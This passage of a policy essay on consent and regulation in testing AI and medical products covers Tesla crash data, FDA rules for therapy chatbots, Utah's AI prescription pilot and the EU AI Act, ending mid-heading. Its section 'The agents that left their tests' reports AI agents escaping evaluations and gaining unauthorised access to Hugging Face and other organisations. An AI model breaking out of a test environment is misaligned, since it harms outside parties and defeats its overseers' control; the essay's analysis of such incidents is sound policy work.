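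The figures show that supervised driving has not produced a wave of crashes over a very large distance, which limits how dangerous the product can be on average. But they don't show that the software is responsible for the difference.

Crash rates for Tesla's self-driving software are hard to compare with those of other cars, partly because drivers choose when to switch it on. Suppose every car, with or without the software, has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on city streets. If 80 percent of the software's miles are on highways, its rate is 0.8 crashes per million miles. If 40 percent of other cars' miles are on highways, their rate is 1.4. The software appears to prevent more than 40 percent of crashes, although it prevents none. Splitting the figures by road type would remove that problem, but it would not adjust for weather, or for Teslas being newer than the average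 car and having different owners.

The comparison also measures the software together with the person correcting it. An alert driver who catches every mistake makes the software look good, but the same software might do badly with a driver who has learned to trust it. Herzberg's death shows that this can happen even when the driver is a paid employee. Tesla's totals also leave out who was hurt. A system could protect the people inside the car very well and still be worse than a human at noticing a person with a bicycle at night.

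Tesla could test the software fairly by offering it to willing owners in randomly chosen weeks, comparing their crashes in those weeks with those in other weeks, and letting outside researchers see the full records. The test would need a great many cars because serious crashes are rare, but Tesla has enough.

### People who could not refuse

Even a favourable result would not settle the question of consent. The owner at the wheel had a warning, a choice and something to gain. Eastman and the resident in Texas, who was not on the road, had none of these. Outsiders harmed by AI agents under test are in the same position.

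Defenders of road testing can point out that pedestrians don't consent to sharing the street with new human drivers either. But the public has a say in that risk through the state, which sets the driving test and can take away licences. Permits for self-driving cars work the same way, as a substitute for consent that no company could collect from everyone on a street. The lack of individual consent therefore matters most where no permit is required. The DMV acts on behalf of a pedestrian in San Francisco when a Waymo approaches, but nobody has checked the software for them beforehand if the car is a Tesla supervised by its owner.

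Researchers who study emergency treatment face a similar problem, because they sometimes have to enrol unconscious patients, who cannot consent. The FDA allows this only under strict conditions, including consulting the community the patients will come from and announcing the study publicly before it starts. California's notice requirement for driverless testing partly resembles this, since companies must tell local authorities which streets they will use and when. But the notice goes to officials, who have no power under the DMV's rules to refuse, and it does not cover testing with a safety driver, the kind in which Herzberg was killed.

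## Chatbots that give medical or psychological help

A company testing a medical chatbot can ask every patient for consent, because the patient has to start the conversation. Whether American law requires the company to ask depends mostly on what it says the chatbot is for. A chatbot offered as a treatment for depression is a medical device, so the FDA's rules on trials, consent and promotion apply. Those rules usually do not apply to a general assistant, even when a depressed person has the same conversation with the same underlying model.

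### When software becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device under federal law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excluded software for running a health facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain medical data, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle in ways unrelated to disease. It also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but only if they can check the reasons for its advice, as *Research Involving Super Intelligence* from the National Institutes of Health explains. (The title follows an executive order that renamed AI.) That exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

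Besides the exclusion in the Act, the FDA has a "general wellness" policy for low-risk products, which it loosened in January 2026. An app can coach people on sleep, exercise, stress or mindfulness without becoming a regulated device. According to UMass Lowell, it can lose its wellness status if it makes claims about a disease, sends clinical alerts, attaches diagnostic labels or recommends treatment. The policy therefore doesn't cover an app that offers to relieve depression, even if its methods are gentle.

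Makers offer general chatbots for nearly everything, so these are not wellness products either. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), which covers a meeting on AI and mental health, defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. It counts "AI therapists" as a new kind of device and mentions general-purpose AI separately.

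A firm that sells a language model as a therapist for people with depression needs the FDA's permission to test or sell it. A firm that sells the same model as an assistant probably doesn't, even if it knows that many customers talk to the model about their depression. As with laboratory reagents, that knowledge alone is weak evidence of a medical purpose.

Judging products by their purpose keeps search engines and encyclopedias from being regulated as medical devices, but it now misses most of the activity that the device rules were meant to cover. The law firm Steptoe noted in July 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. Harvard Business Review's 2025 ranking of uses for generative AI put therapy and companionship first. Families are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which never had to pass a medical review.

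In December 2025 the FDA cleared one narrow product, an app from UpDoc that talks to diabetes patients about adjusting their insulin. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, and the language model handles only the conversation.

### Testing a chatbot at a university

A university psychologist who wants to test whether a chatbot relieves depression in students has a lot to do before any student uses it.

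A researcher who tests a chatbot as a treatment for depression has to describe its purpose to an institutional review board (IRB). UMass Lowell tells its researchers that calling a tool "wellness", "educational" or "research only" is not enough if the study's design, recruitment posters or app screens show that they are evaluating it as a treatment. Because depression is a disease, her chatbot is an investigational device.

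She then has to propose a level of risk and defend it, not just state that the study poses minimal risk. A chatbot that might talk to suicidal students would probably count as a significant risk device, so she would also need an investigational device exemption (IDE).

UMass Lowell suggests that the consent form explain what the AI does in the study, that it can be wrong, and that nobody has established that it is safe or effective for this purpose. Students should also learn which outside companies receive their conversations and whether anyone may read them. The form should not promise protections that the researcher cannot verify, such as deletion of data held by the company that supplies the model.

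The board will also ask what happens when a student mentions suicide. The researcher needs a procedure for passing the conversation to a qualified person, a time limit for that person to respond, rules for stopping the study, and a way for students to reach help that does not depend on AI. She should use the same version of the model throughout the study if she can. UMass Lowell suggests that she pause enrolment if the supplier changes the model significantly. She should get the board's approval before making any change that affects risk.

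Research can need review even if it involves no conversation with a chatbot. The Common Rule does not cover research that uses only de-identified data, but the FDA's rules do not exempt such research. NIH therefore tells its scientists that training a model on human data to detect who might develop a disease requires IRB review, even if the data is de-identified.

### The same tool as a wellness app

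A company can avoid these requirements by calling a very similar chatbot a companion for stress and low mood, leaving out the word "depression", and releasing it in an app store. Usually no board reviews its plan for a user in crisis, and the company can advertise, charge and replace the model as it likes. Koko's studies of people in distress came close to this arrangement, although Koko was a non-profit.

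Even if the psychologist also limited her study to wellness, her board would still review it. Some of the board's requirements would be excessive for an app that reminds people to drink water. But the wellness category suits chatbots poorly because their conversations don't stay within it. Unlike a breathing exercise, a chatbot that asks how someone slept may get a reply about suicidal thoughts.

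### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices using AI that writes or speaks its own answers. The agency presented the paper as a basis for discussion, not as guidance or a change of policy, and left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. It took comments until 19 October.

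The agency has usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the possible range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage that RAPS quotes.

The FDA has proposed an evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test medical students' knowledge and judgment and then watch them work, rather than testing them on every case they will ever meet. In its press release, the FDA calls this approach competency assessment and divides it into benchmarking and clinical confirmation, both done before the device reaches patients.

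How much of each a firm must do would depend on how far the software directs or takes action by itself and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The agency may rate software for patients as riskier than software for doctors, because patients cannot spot its mistakes.

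Benchmarking means running many tests, without patients, on the finished product and not just the model inside it. The paper lists ten areas to test. Testers would check whether the device recognises an emergency that develops slowly over a long conversation, whether a manipulative user can push it beyond its purpose, and whether it expresses uncertainty. They would also check its dose calculations, whether it gives consistent answers to the same question in different words, and how well it serves people with different accents or levels of literacy. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, so a chatbot that tells every user to go to hospital would score badly.

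Clinical confirmation could take five forms, which expose patients to the device to different degrees:

1. running it on records of past patients;
2. running it silently alongside real care, where nobody acts on its output;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. having independent clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes with randomization.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study.

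### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The agency also asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely once it is on the market. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for changes in the device's performance. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for this monitoring, although hospitals, insurers and others might have a role.

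Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices past the FDA, is strongly in favour. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model in one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues through every update and catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would save money, but its argument is partly right. Suppose a device seriously harms one user in a thousand. A trial with 300 people would record no such harm about three times in four. Among 100,000 customers, about 100 would be harmed, and a firm monitoring carefully would probably notice.

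That is a reason to monitor as well as to test. The FDA is asking whether monitoring can replace some of the testing. If the agency accepts the resulting uncertainty, patients will use the device while the manufacturer is still finding out how dangerous it is. Because they are customers rather than trial subjects, they may have neither a consent form nor an IRB, and the company that collects the safety data also earns money from each additional user. The FDA did not name consent among the topics when it announced the paper.

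This uncomfortably resembles the case of Synthes, whose managers decided to learn from more operations how much risk was too much. The differences are large, since the FDA would know about the uncertainty, would have seen the benchmark results, and could set the terms of the monitoring. The agency could also require firms to tell patients what remains unknown, which would cost far less than a trial.

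### Limbic's therapy by telephone

Limbic makes AI for mental health services. Its voice product, Unpacked, conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment, over the telephone. Patients can also call at any hour. The FDA has not authorized Unpacked, but it chose Limbic for a pilot called TEMPO, in which the agency does not enforce some of its requirements while selected companies treat Medicare patients and gather data for a later application. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic submitted more than 100 pages to join the pilot, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Limbic says patients began to get access on 27 August 2026.

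*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes the safeguards in Limbic's service. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. Limbic's own clinicians supervise every patient, review sessions, receive safety alerts as they happen and can take over the treatment. Software around the language model screens what the patient says and checks each reply before the voice speaks it.

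The best public evidence is a trial in *Nature Medicine* that randomly assigned 227 people with complaints such as low mood or worry to one session with a licensed therapist, a general language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's version scored 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, against 3.2 for the model alone, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored as well as the top tenth of the human sessions.

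This is much stronger evidence than most AI products have at launch. It supports the claim that Limbic's software conducts a good session, but it does not show that patients recover. Giese points out that the scale measures conversation quality and that nobody in the trial had a full course of treatment. The volunteers also differed from the patients Limbic now treats, who have clinically significant depression or anxiety.

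There is less evidence on danger. The trial left out people who reported being at risk of harming themselves, so it could not test how the system responds to them. Limbic did test the filter that looks for suicidal or violent messages, which got an F1 score of 0.69. That score combines the share of risky messages the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. If the two shares were equal, the filter would miss about three risky messages in ten. A patient in danger will often send more than one such message, and the clinicians provide another check. But patients who were not suicidal at the start of the trial could still become so weeks later.

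Limbic also analysed 19,674 real conversations with 8,920 users, most of them on a public well-being app in North America. People looking for everyday support therefore helped supply the evidence for a treatment device. Giese recommends that other companies also start with a low-risk product, perhaps a wellness one, gather evidence from its users, and then move to riskier uses. This is sensible business advice, but it means testing medical products on wellness users without the consent that medical testing requires.

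Unpacked's patients are better protected than the users of a wellness app. The FDA chose Limbic and looked at its evidence beforehand, and a named clinician is responsible for each patient. But Limbic has more commercial freedom than the sponsor of an ordinary trial. It can publicise the service, and Medicare pays it according to patients' results, which gives it a reason to treat them well but also to report that they improved. Patients pay nothing because Limbic is waiving their share of the bill.

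### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a different arrangement, in which the state itself waives the rules. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions there for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the programme the first of its kind to be approved by a state. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either renews the drug for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

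Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state promises not to enforce its licensing laws against the chatbot for a year. It cannot waive federal law, which the agreement leaves in force, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

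#### What patients learn and who checks

Before the chatbot deals with a request, Doctronic must identify itself and tell the patient that they are talking to generative AI, exactly how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures. The company also promised to notify patients about the programme, ask for their consent and let them request a human doctor at any time. That is more than any general chatbot offers. But the required disclosures do not include the risk of a wrong renewal, which a consent form for a trial would have to explain.

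Doctors check the chatbot's work in three phases. A doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of decisions each month. Dinsmore describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would make it longer. The protocol does not require these doctors to be independent of Doctronic.

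The last phase would be poor at catching rare mistakes. If ten harmful renewals went out in a month, a 5 percent sample would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time. Pharmacists are another check because they know a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a doctor.

To support the proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Judging whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them is a different task, and the study provides little evidence about it.

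#### What the state has published

Utah has published the agreement, the list of drugs and accounts of how the pilot is going, which is far more than companies usually release about a preview. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot after about three months. A licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, so the chatbot was not yet renewing prescriptions on its own. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

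The January launch of Utah's AI prescription pilot surprised the state's medical licensing board, which called for a halt in April because of the risks to patients. The state refused, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). A hospital's IRB could have stopped a similar trial, but the licensing board could only object.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered some of the criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the chatbot to see a patient's full medical record, since the pharmacy database shows which drugs people collected but not their blood tests or recent diagnoses. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. It pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information, and that about a fifth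 of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring full records might exclude the people the pilot could help most.

Proposals in the office's memo weaken its argument that a full record would add little because the list of about 190 drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory tests. The memo proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The pilot had been running for four months by then, although doctors were still checking each renewal.

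The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

The memo is unusually candid about the pilot's purpose. The office wrote that nobody can yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence, and that the value of the data would probably outweigh the limited remaining risks. An IRB weighs risk against knowledge in much the same way before it approves a study, but in Utah the office that had set up the pilot made that judgment itself.

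By October 2026, the state also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's first year ended that month, and its agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

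## The European Union's consent rule for testing AI in real-world conditions

Utah sets terms for one company at a time, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets general terms that resemble the rules for a medical trial. A regulator approves the plan, the test has a time limit, and participants must consent and may leave. But these terms cover only some systems, and only until the firm starts selling them, so most Europeans who try an AI preview never see a consent form.

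### Research inside and outside the laboratory

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model until a firm places it on the market or puts it into service. A firm places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU, and puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or starts using it for its own purposes. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as covering everything before that point, including training a model and later work to improve it.

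MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check the system against the law's requirements. It calls a person who takes part a "subject". American definitions of research depend on the investigator's aim or the type of product, while the AI Act's definition depends mostly on where and when the test takes place.

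### The conditions in Article 60

Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants and wants to test it on real applicants. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, along with education, credit, policing, border control and several others. Before the test starts, the company has to meet the conditions below, taken from the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*.

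| Condition | Exception or limit |
|---|---|
| The national market surveillance authority, which polices products, approves a written plan | If it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval |
| The company registers the test under an EU-wide number | Police, migration and border tests go into a non-public part of the database, and critical infrastructure has its own procedure |
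| The test lasts no longer than necessary, and six months at most | The company can add six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why |
| Every subject gives informed consent | Police tests that asking would make impossible, provided that the test and its outcome do the subjects no harm and the company deletes their data |
| Subjects can withdraw at any time, without a reason or a penalty, and have their data deleted | Withdrawal does not affect what the company has already done |
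| Qualified people oversee the test | None |
| People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output | None |

The company must also protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it does. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the company is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

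An applicant in this test would have far more protection than a ChatGPT user had in 2022, but the test counts as approved if the regulator misses a deadline. An American device trial cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it, whereas Article 60 creates no ethics committee and leaves ethical review to other laws.

According to Springlex's *Article 61*, the company must get subjects' consent before the test, after clearly explaining its purpose, its duration and any "possible inconvenience" it may involve. The company must also tell them that they can refuse and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. "Inconvenience" understates the harm of losing a job because of an untested ranking, and the Belmont commission would have expected the company to describe the risks. Applicants may also doubt that refusing is safe. The Act forbids any penalty for withdrawing, but someone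 who withdraws and then doesn't get the job will struggle to prove why they were rejected.

The police exception is more worrying because subjects do not know they are being tested on and the test's registration is not public, so hardly anyone outside the authorities could check that the test had done them no harm.

The requirement that people can disregard the output suits ranking software, since a recruiter can ignore the list and read the applications again. It would be much harder to meet for a chatbot that counsels people in distress, because they can't disregard its advice once they have acted on it.

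Article 60 also has no equivalent of the American bans on advertising a product under test or charging full price for it.

A firm can instead test in a regulatory "sandbox" under Article 57, where a national authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the firm. The plan can include tests on people in real conditions. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's advice in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

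### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its duties on high-risk systems had taken effect. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

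The law also extended the testing rules in Article 60 to AI in products, such as toys and lifts, that fall under certain EU safety laws. Article 60 previously covered only the uses in Annex III.

For a second group of products, including cars and aircraft, the amendment added an article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*. It lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests and write its own framework for them. The framework must keep most of Article 60, including consent, withdrawal, the time limit and incident reports. The authority and the firm must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence should not count as approval. The requirements to register in the EU database and to ensure that people can reverse and disregard the output do not carry over.

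Dropping the last condition makes practical sense, because nobody can undo the effects of a car braking too late. But that condition was one of the few that could protect people who had never agreed to the test. The consent rule covers participants, and it is unclear whether a pedestrian crossing the road counts as one. Article 60a still requires a high level of protection for health and safety, but it leaves each government to work out what that means on its own roads.

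The delay gives the company with the ranking software a reason to skip the test. Article 60 applies only before sale, and the duties on sellers do not start until December 2027. If the company sells the software now without the test, it avoids both, though it must still obey data protection and discrimination law. American device law bans test marketing to remove this incentive.

### Why a preview needs no consent form

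A firm that puts a chatbot online has placed it on the market, even if it calls the chatbot a "preview". Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, list ways of placing on the market a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, these include building the model into a chatbot that people reach through a website or mobile app, whether or not they pay.

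Calling the release "research" would not help the firm either, because the separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an argument by Hacker and colleagues that a public release probably never has science as its sole purpose. That seems right, especially once the firm sells subscriptions.

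European law therefore relies less on labels such as "preview" than a user might fear, but this does little for the people using the preview. Once the chatbot is on the market, the testing rules no longer apply, and the firm has only product duties. It must tell people that they are talking to a machine and document its model. If the model is among the most powerful, the firm must also assess and reduce the risks to society. None of these duties requires the firm to tell users what it hopes to learn from them or to ask for their consent.

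A company that tries ranking software on fifty job applicants needs a regulator's approval and each applicant's consent, but a company that opens a chatbot to fifty million people needs neither, even if some of them are recruiters who paste applications into it. Article 60 also doesn't cover an update that the chatbot company tries on a sample of its users, because the chatbot is already on the market.

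The AI Act's research exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and Article 60 covers only systems listed as high-risk. If a firm tests an unlisted kind of system on a few hundred people before release, neither provision applies. The Act then does not require those people's consent, although data protection law may require it for some uses of their data.

There is a good argument from choice for drawing the line here, but it doesn't address what users know. An applicant does not choose the software that ranks her, and consent gives her some control over it. A chatbot user chooses to open the chatbot and can close it. Asking fifty million people for consent would also add another box to tick, while product duties apply for as long as the product is on sale. But the people who received OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025 had chosen to use ChatGPT, and they had no way of knowing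 that the company had changed how it behaved.

### Colonna's objection and the case for the exemption

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, thinks the Act's treatment of research invites regulatory arbitrage, in which firms pick the lighter set of rules. According to the abstract in Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that the draft Act had failed to recognise that researchers now work across disciplines and in projects that bring together public and private bodies. A company that develops a product with a university could present much of the work as research, and it would be hard to tell where the research ended.

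*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of conduct "avoision", which means defeating a law's purpose without quite breaking it. Its taxonomy of ways firms might do this to the AI Act begins with the Act's scope.

Colonna was writing about a draft. In the final Act, the words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) make the scientific exemption fairly narrow. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives medical examples. A system that never leaves a research laboratory is exempt, but a diagnostic system in routine patient care is not, and neither is a commercial tool that a hospital uses only for research. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system that its makers built for practical use and later devoted entirely to research, and EU law has no common definition of scientific research to settle the question.

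Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, looks for a definition of scientific research in the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes it from research aimed at a product. Under that law, scientific research is done on a small scale in controlled conditions, while product research can be done at factory scale. By the same distinction, building a small, deliberately flawed AI model to study how it misbehaves would be scientific research, but finding a better way to train a company's next model would not. He admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale.

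His reading addresses part of Colonna's worry, because most research at an AI company aims at its products. But Article 2(8) also exempts product research until the firm puts the system to use, so a firm that keeps a model in the laboratory does not need to show that its work is scientific.

There are good reasons for the exemption. Regulators could not usefully inspect every experiment, and a model that stays in a laboratory can hurt few people. Researchers who build misbehaving models to understand them would be among the first to suffer from stricter rules. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act can catch ordinary academic work despite its exemptions. Unlike companies, university research groups usually can't pay lawyers to argue about whether the Act covers their work. If regulators read "sole purpose" too rigidly, they may discourage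 legitimate work between universities and firms.

Colonna's argument almost certainly applies in reverse to consumer chatbots, because a firm that wants to study the public without asking for consent is better off selling its product than calling it research. The exemption matters more for what companies do before release. It rests on the assumption that a test inside a company affects only that company, which proved false several times in the summer of 2026.

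### The agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, had broken in during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

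In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes an incident in May, when OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the AI Act requires. In early September, MLex reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

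#### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It started by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether any of the organisations were in the EU.

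Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as done to gather data in real conditions, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a closed environment. On a literal reading, a test remains a laboratory test even if the agents escape by accident.

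In reply, the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. It also told Soares that the makers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

Pistillo's analysis partly supports the first reply. He thinks the testing exemption ends when a company starts using a model for its own work, even if it never sells it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. If OpenAI's staff were already relying on that model for their work, Pistillo's reading would bring it under the Act, unless its sole purpose was scientific research. If they were only evaluating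 it, the exemption seems more likely to apply. Article 2(8) covers testing only before release, so if OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the exemption would be a poor defence for later tests of that model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption does cover escaped models, he said, the Act needs updating. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, rejects that reading because it would create a "regulatory black hole" around any agent that leaves its test. He is right that it would, but that does not show the reading is wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on a market, so it is awkward to apply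 to something that escaped before anyone sold it.

The Commission's better argument is probably that the company breached its duty to manage risk throughout a model's life. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. With this argument, the Commission would examine what the company did before the test and would not have to decide whether an escape is a kind of release. It would still have to show that the duty applies to a model the company has never released.

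Accounts also differ on what the AI Office could do if it won. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that it could not keep models off the European market and that its strongest power was to impose fines. Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither power is much use against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested a more practical step to Soares, restricting the models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem.

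Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports on future incidents. The duty is clearer for the company testing its ranking software on job applicants, because Article 60 requires it to report any serious incident.

#### People outside the test

Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to be part of OpenAI's evaluation. The staff who had to deal with the break-in were not using the agents, and they were not subjects under the Act because they had not taken part in a test. Article 60 would not have helped them even if it had applied, because a firm can ask for consent only from people it expects to affect. Like them, Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Arizona, was affected by a test she was not taking part in.

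They might seek compensation afterwards, but under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against its will. That defence makes sense for stolen goods. Gori asks whether an AI company should be able to use it by saying it never wanted its agents to get out, or should have to show what it did to keep them in.

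## Which releases should count as experiments, and what protection should follow

Hugging Face's staff and the patients who received Norian cement both bore the risk while a company learned something, and nobody had asked either group. The table covers the same five questions for these and the other main cases.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was the risk unknown? | Did the firm use the release to find out? | Did it promote or sell meanwhile? | Did people know, and could they refuse? | Could an outsider review or stop it? |
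|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norian cement | Yes, despite warning signs | Yes | Yes | No | No, Synthes avoided the FDA |
| Bard's Probes B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The FDA, once it found out |
| Retatrutide sold "for research" | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | Buyers could refuse but knew little | The FDA, after sale |
| Facebook's hidden posts | Largely | Yes, about emotions | No | No | No |
| Koko's crisis study | Yes | Yes | No | Only through terms of service | No |
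| Zurich's Reddit accounts | Yes | Yes, about persuasion | No | No | A committee, by advice only |
| ChatGPT preview, 2022 | Yes | Yes, as announced | Yes, after nine weeks | Told of faults, free to leave | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | It measured preference | Yes | No | No |
| Uber's cars in Arizona | Yes | Yes | It carried passengers | Passengers yes, pedestrians no | Hardly |
| Tesla's beta | Yes | To some degree | Yes | Drivers yes, others no | NHTSA, afterwards |
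| California's driverless tests | Partly | Yes | Free rides only | Passengers mostly, pedestrians no | Yes, the DMV |
| Doctronic in Utah | Partly | Yes | Yes, at $4 a renewal | Mostly | The state office that set it up |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | Yes | Yes, about the models | No | No | No |

The answers about risk are nearly the same across the cases, so uncertainty alone distinguishes few of them. In about half of the cases, the firm sold the product while learning from it, which the device rules allow only to recover costs. Consent was weakest in the device cases and the secret online tests, and bystanders did not consent in any case. Outsiders had real power beforehand only in California and Utah, where the firm needed a government's permission to operate legally. The retatrutide trade differs from the other cases because its customers run the risks of an experiment but nobody learns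 anything from them.

### Four possible criteria

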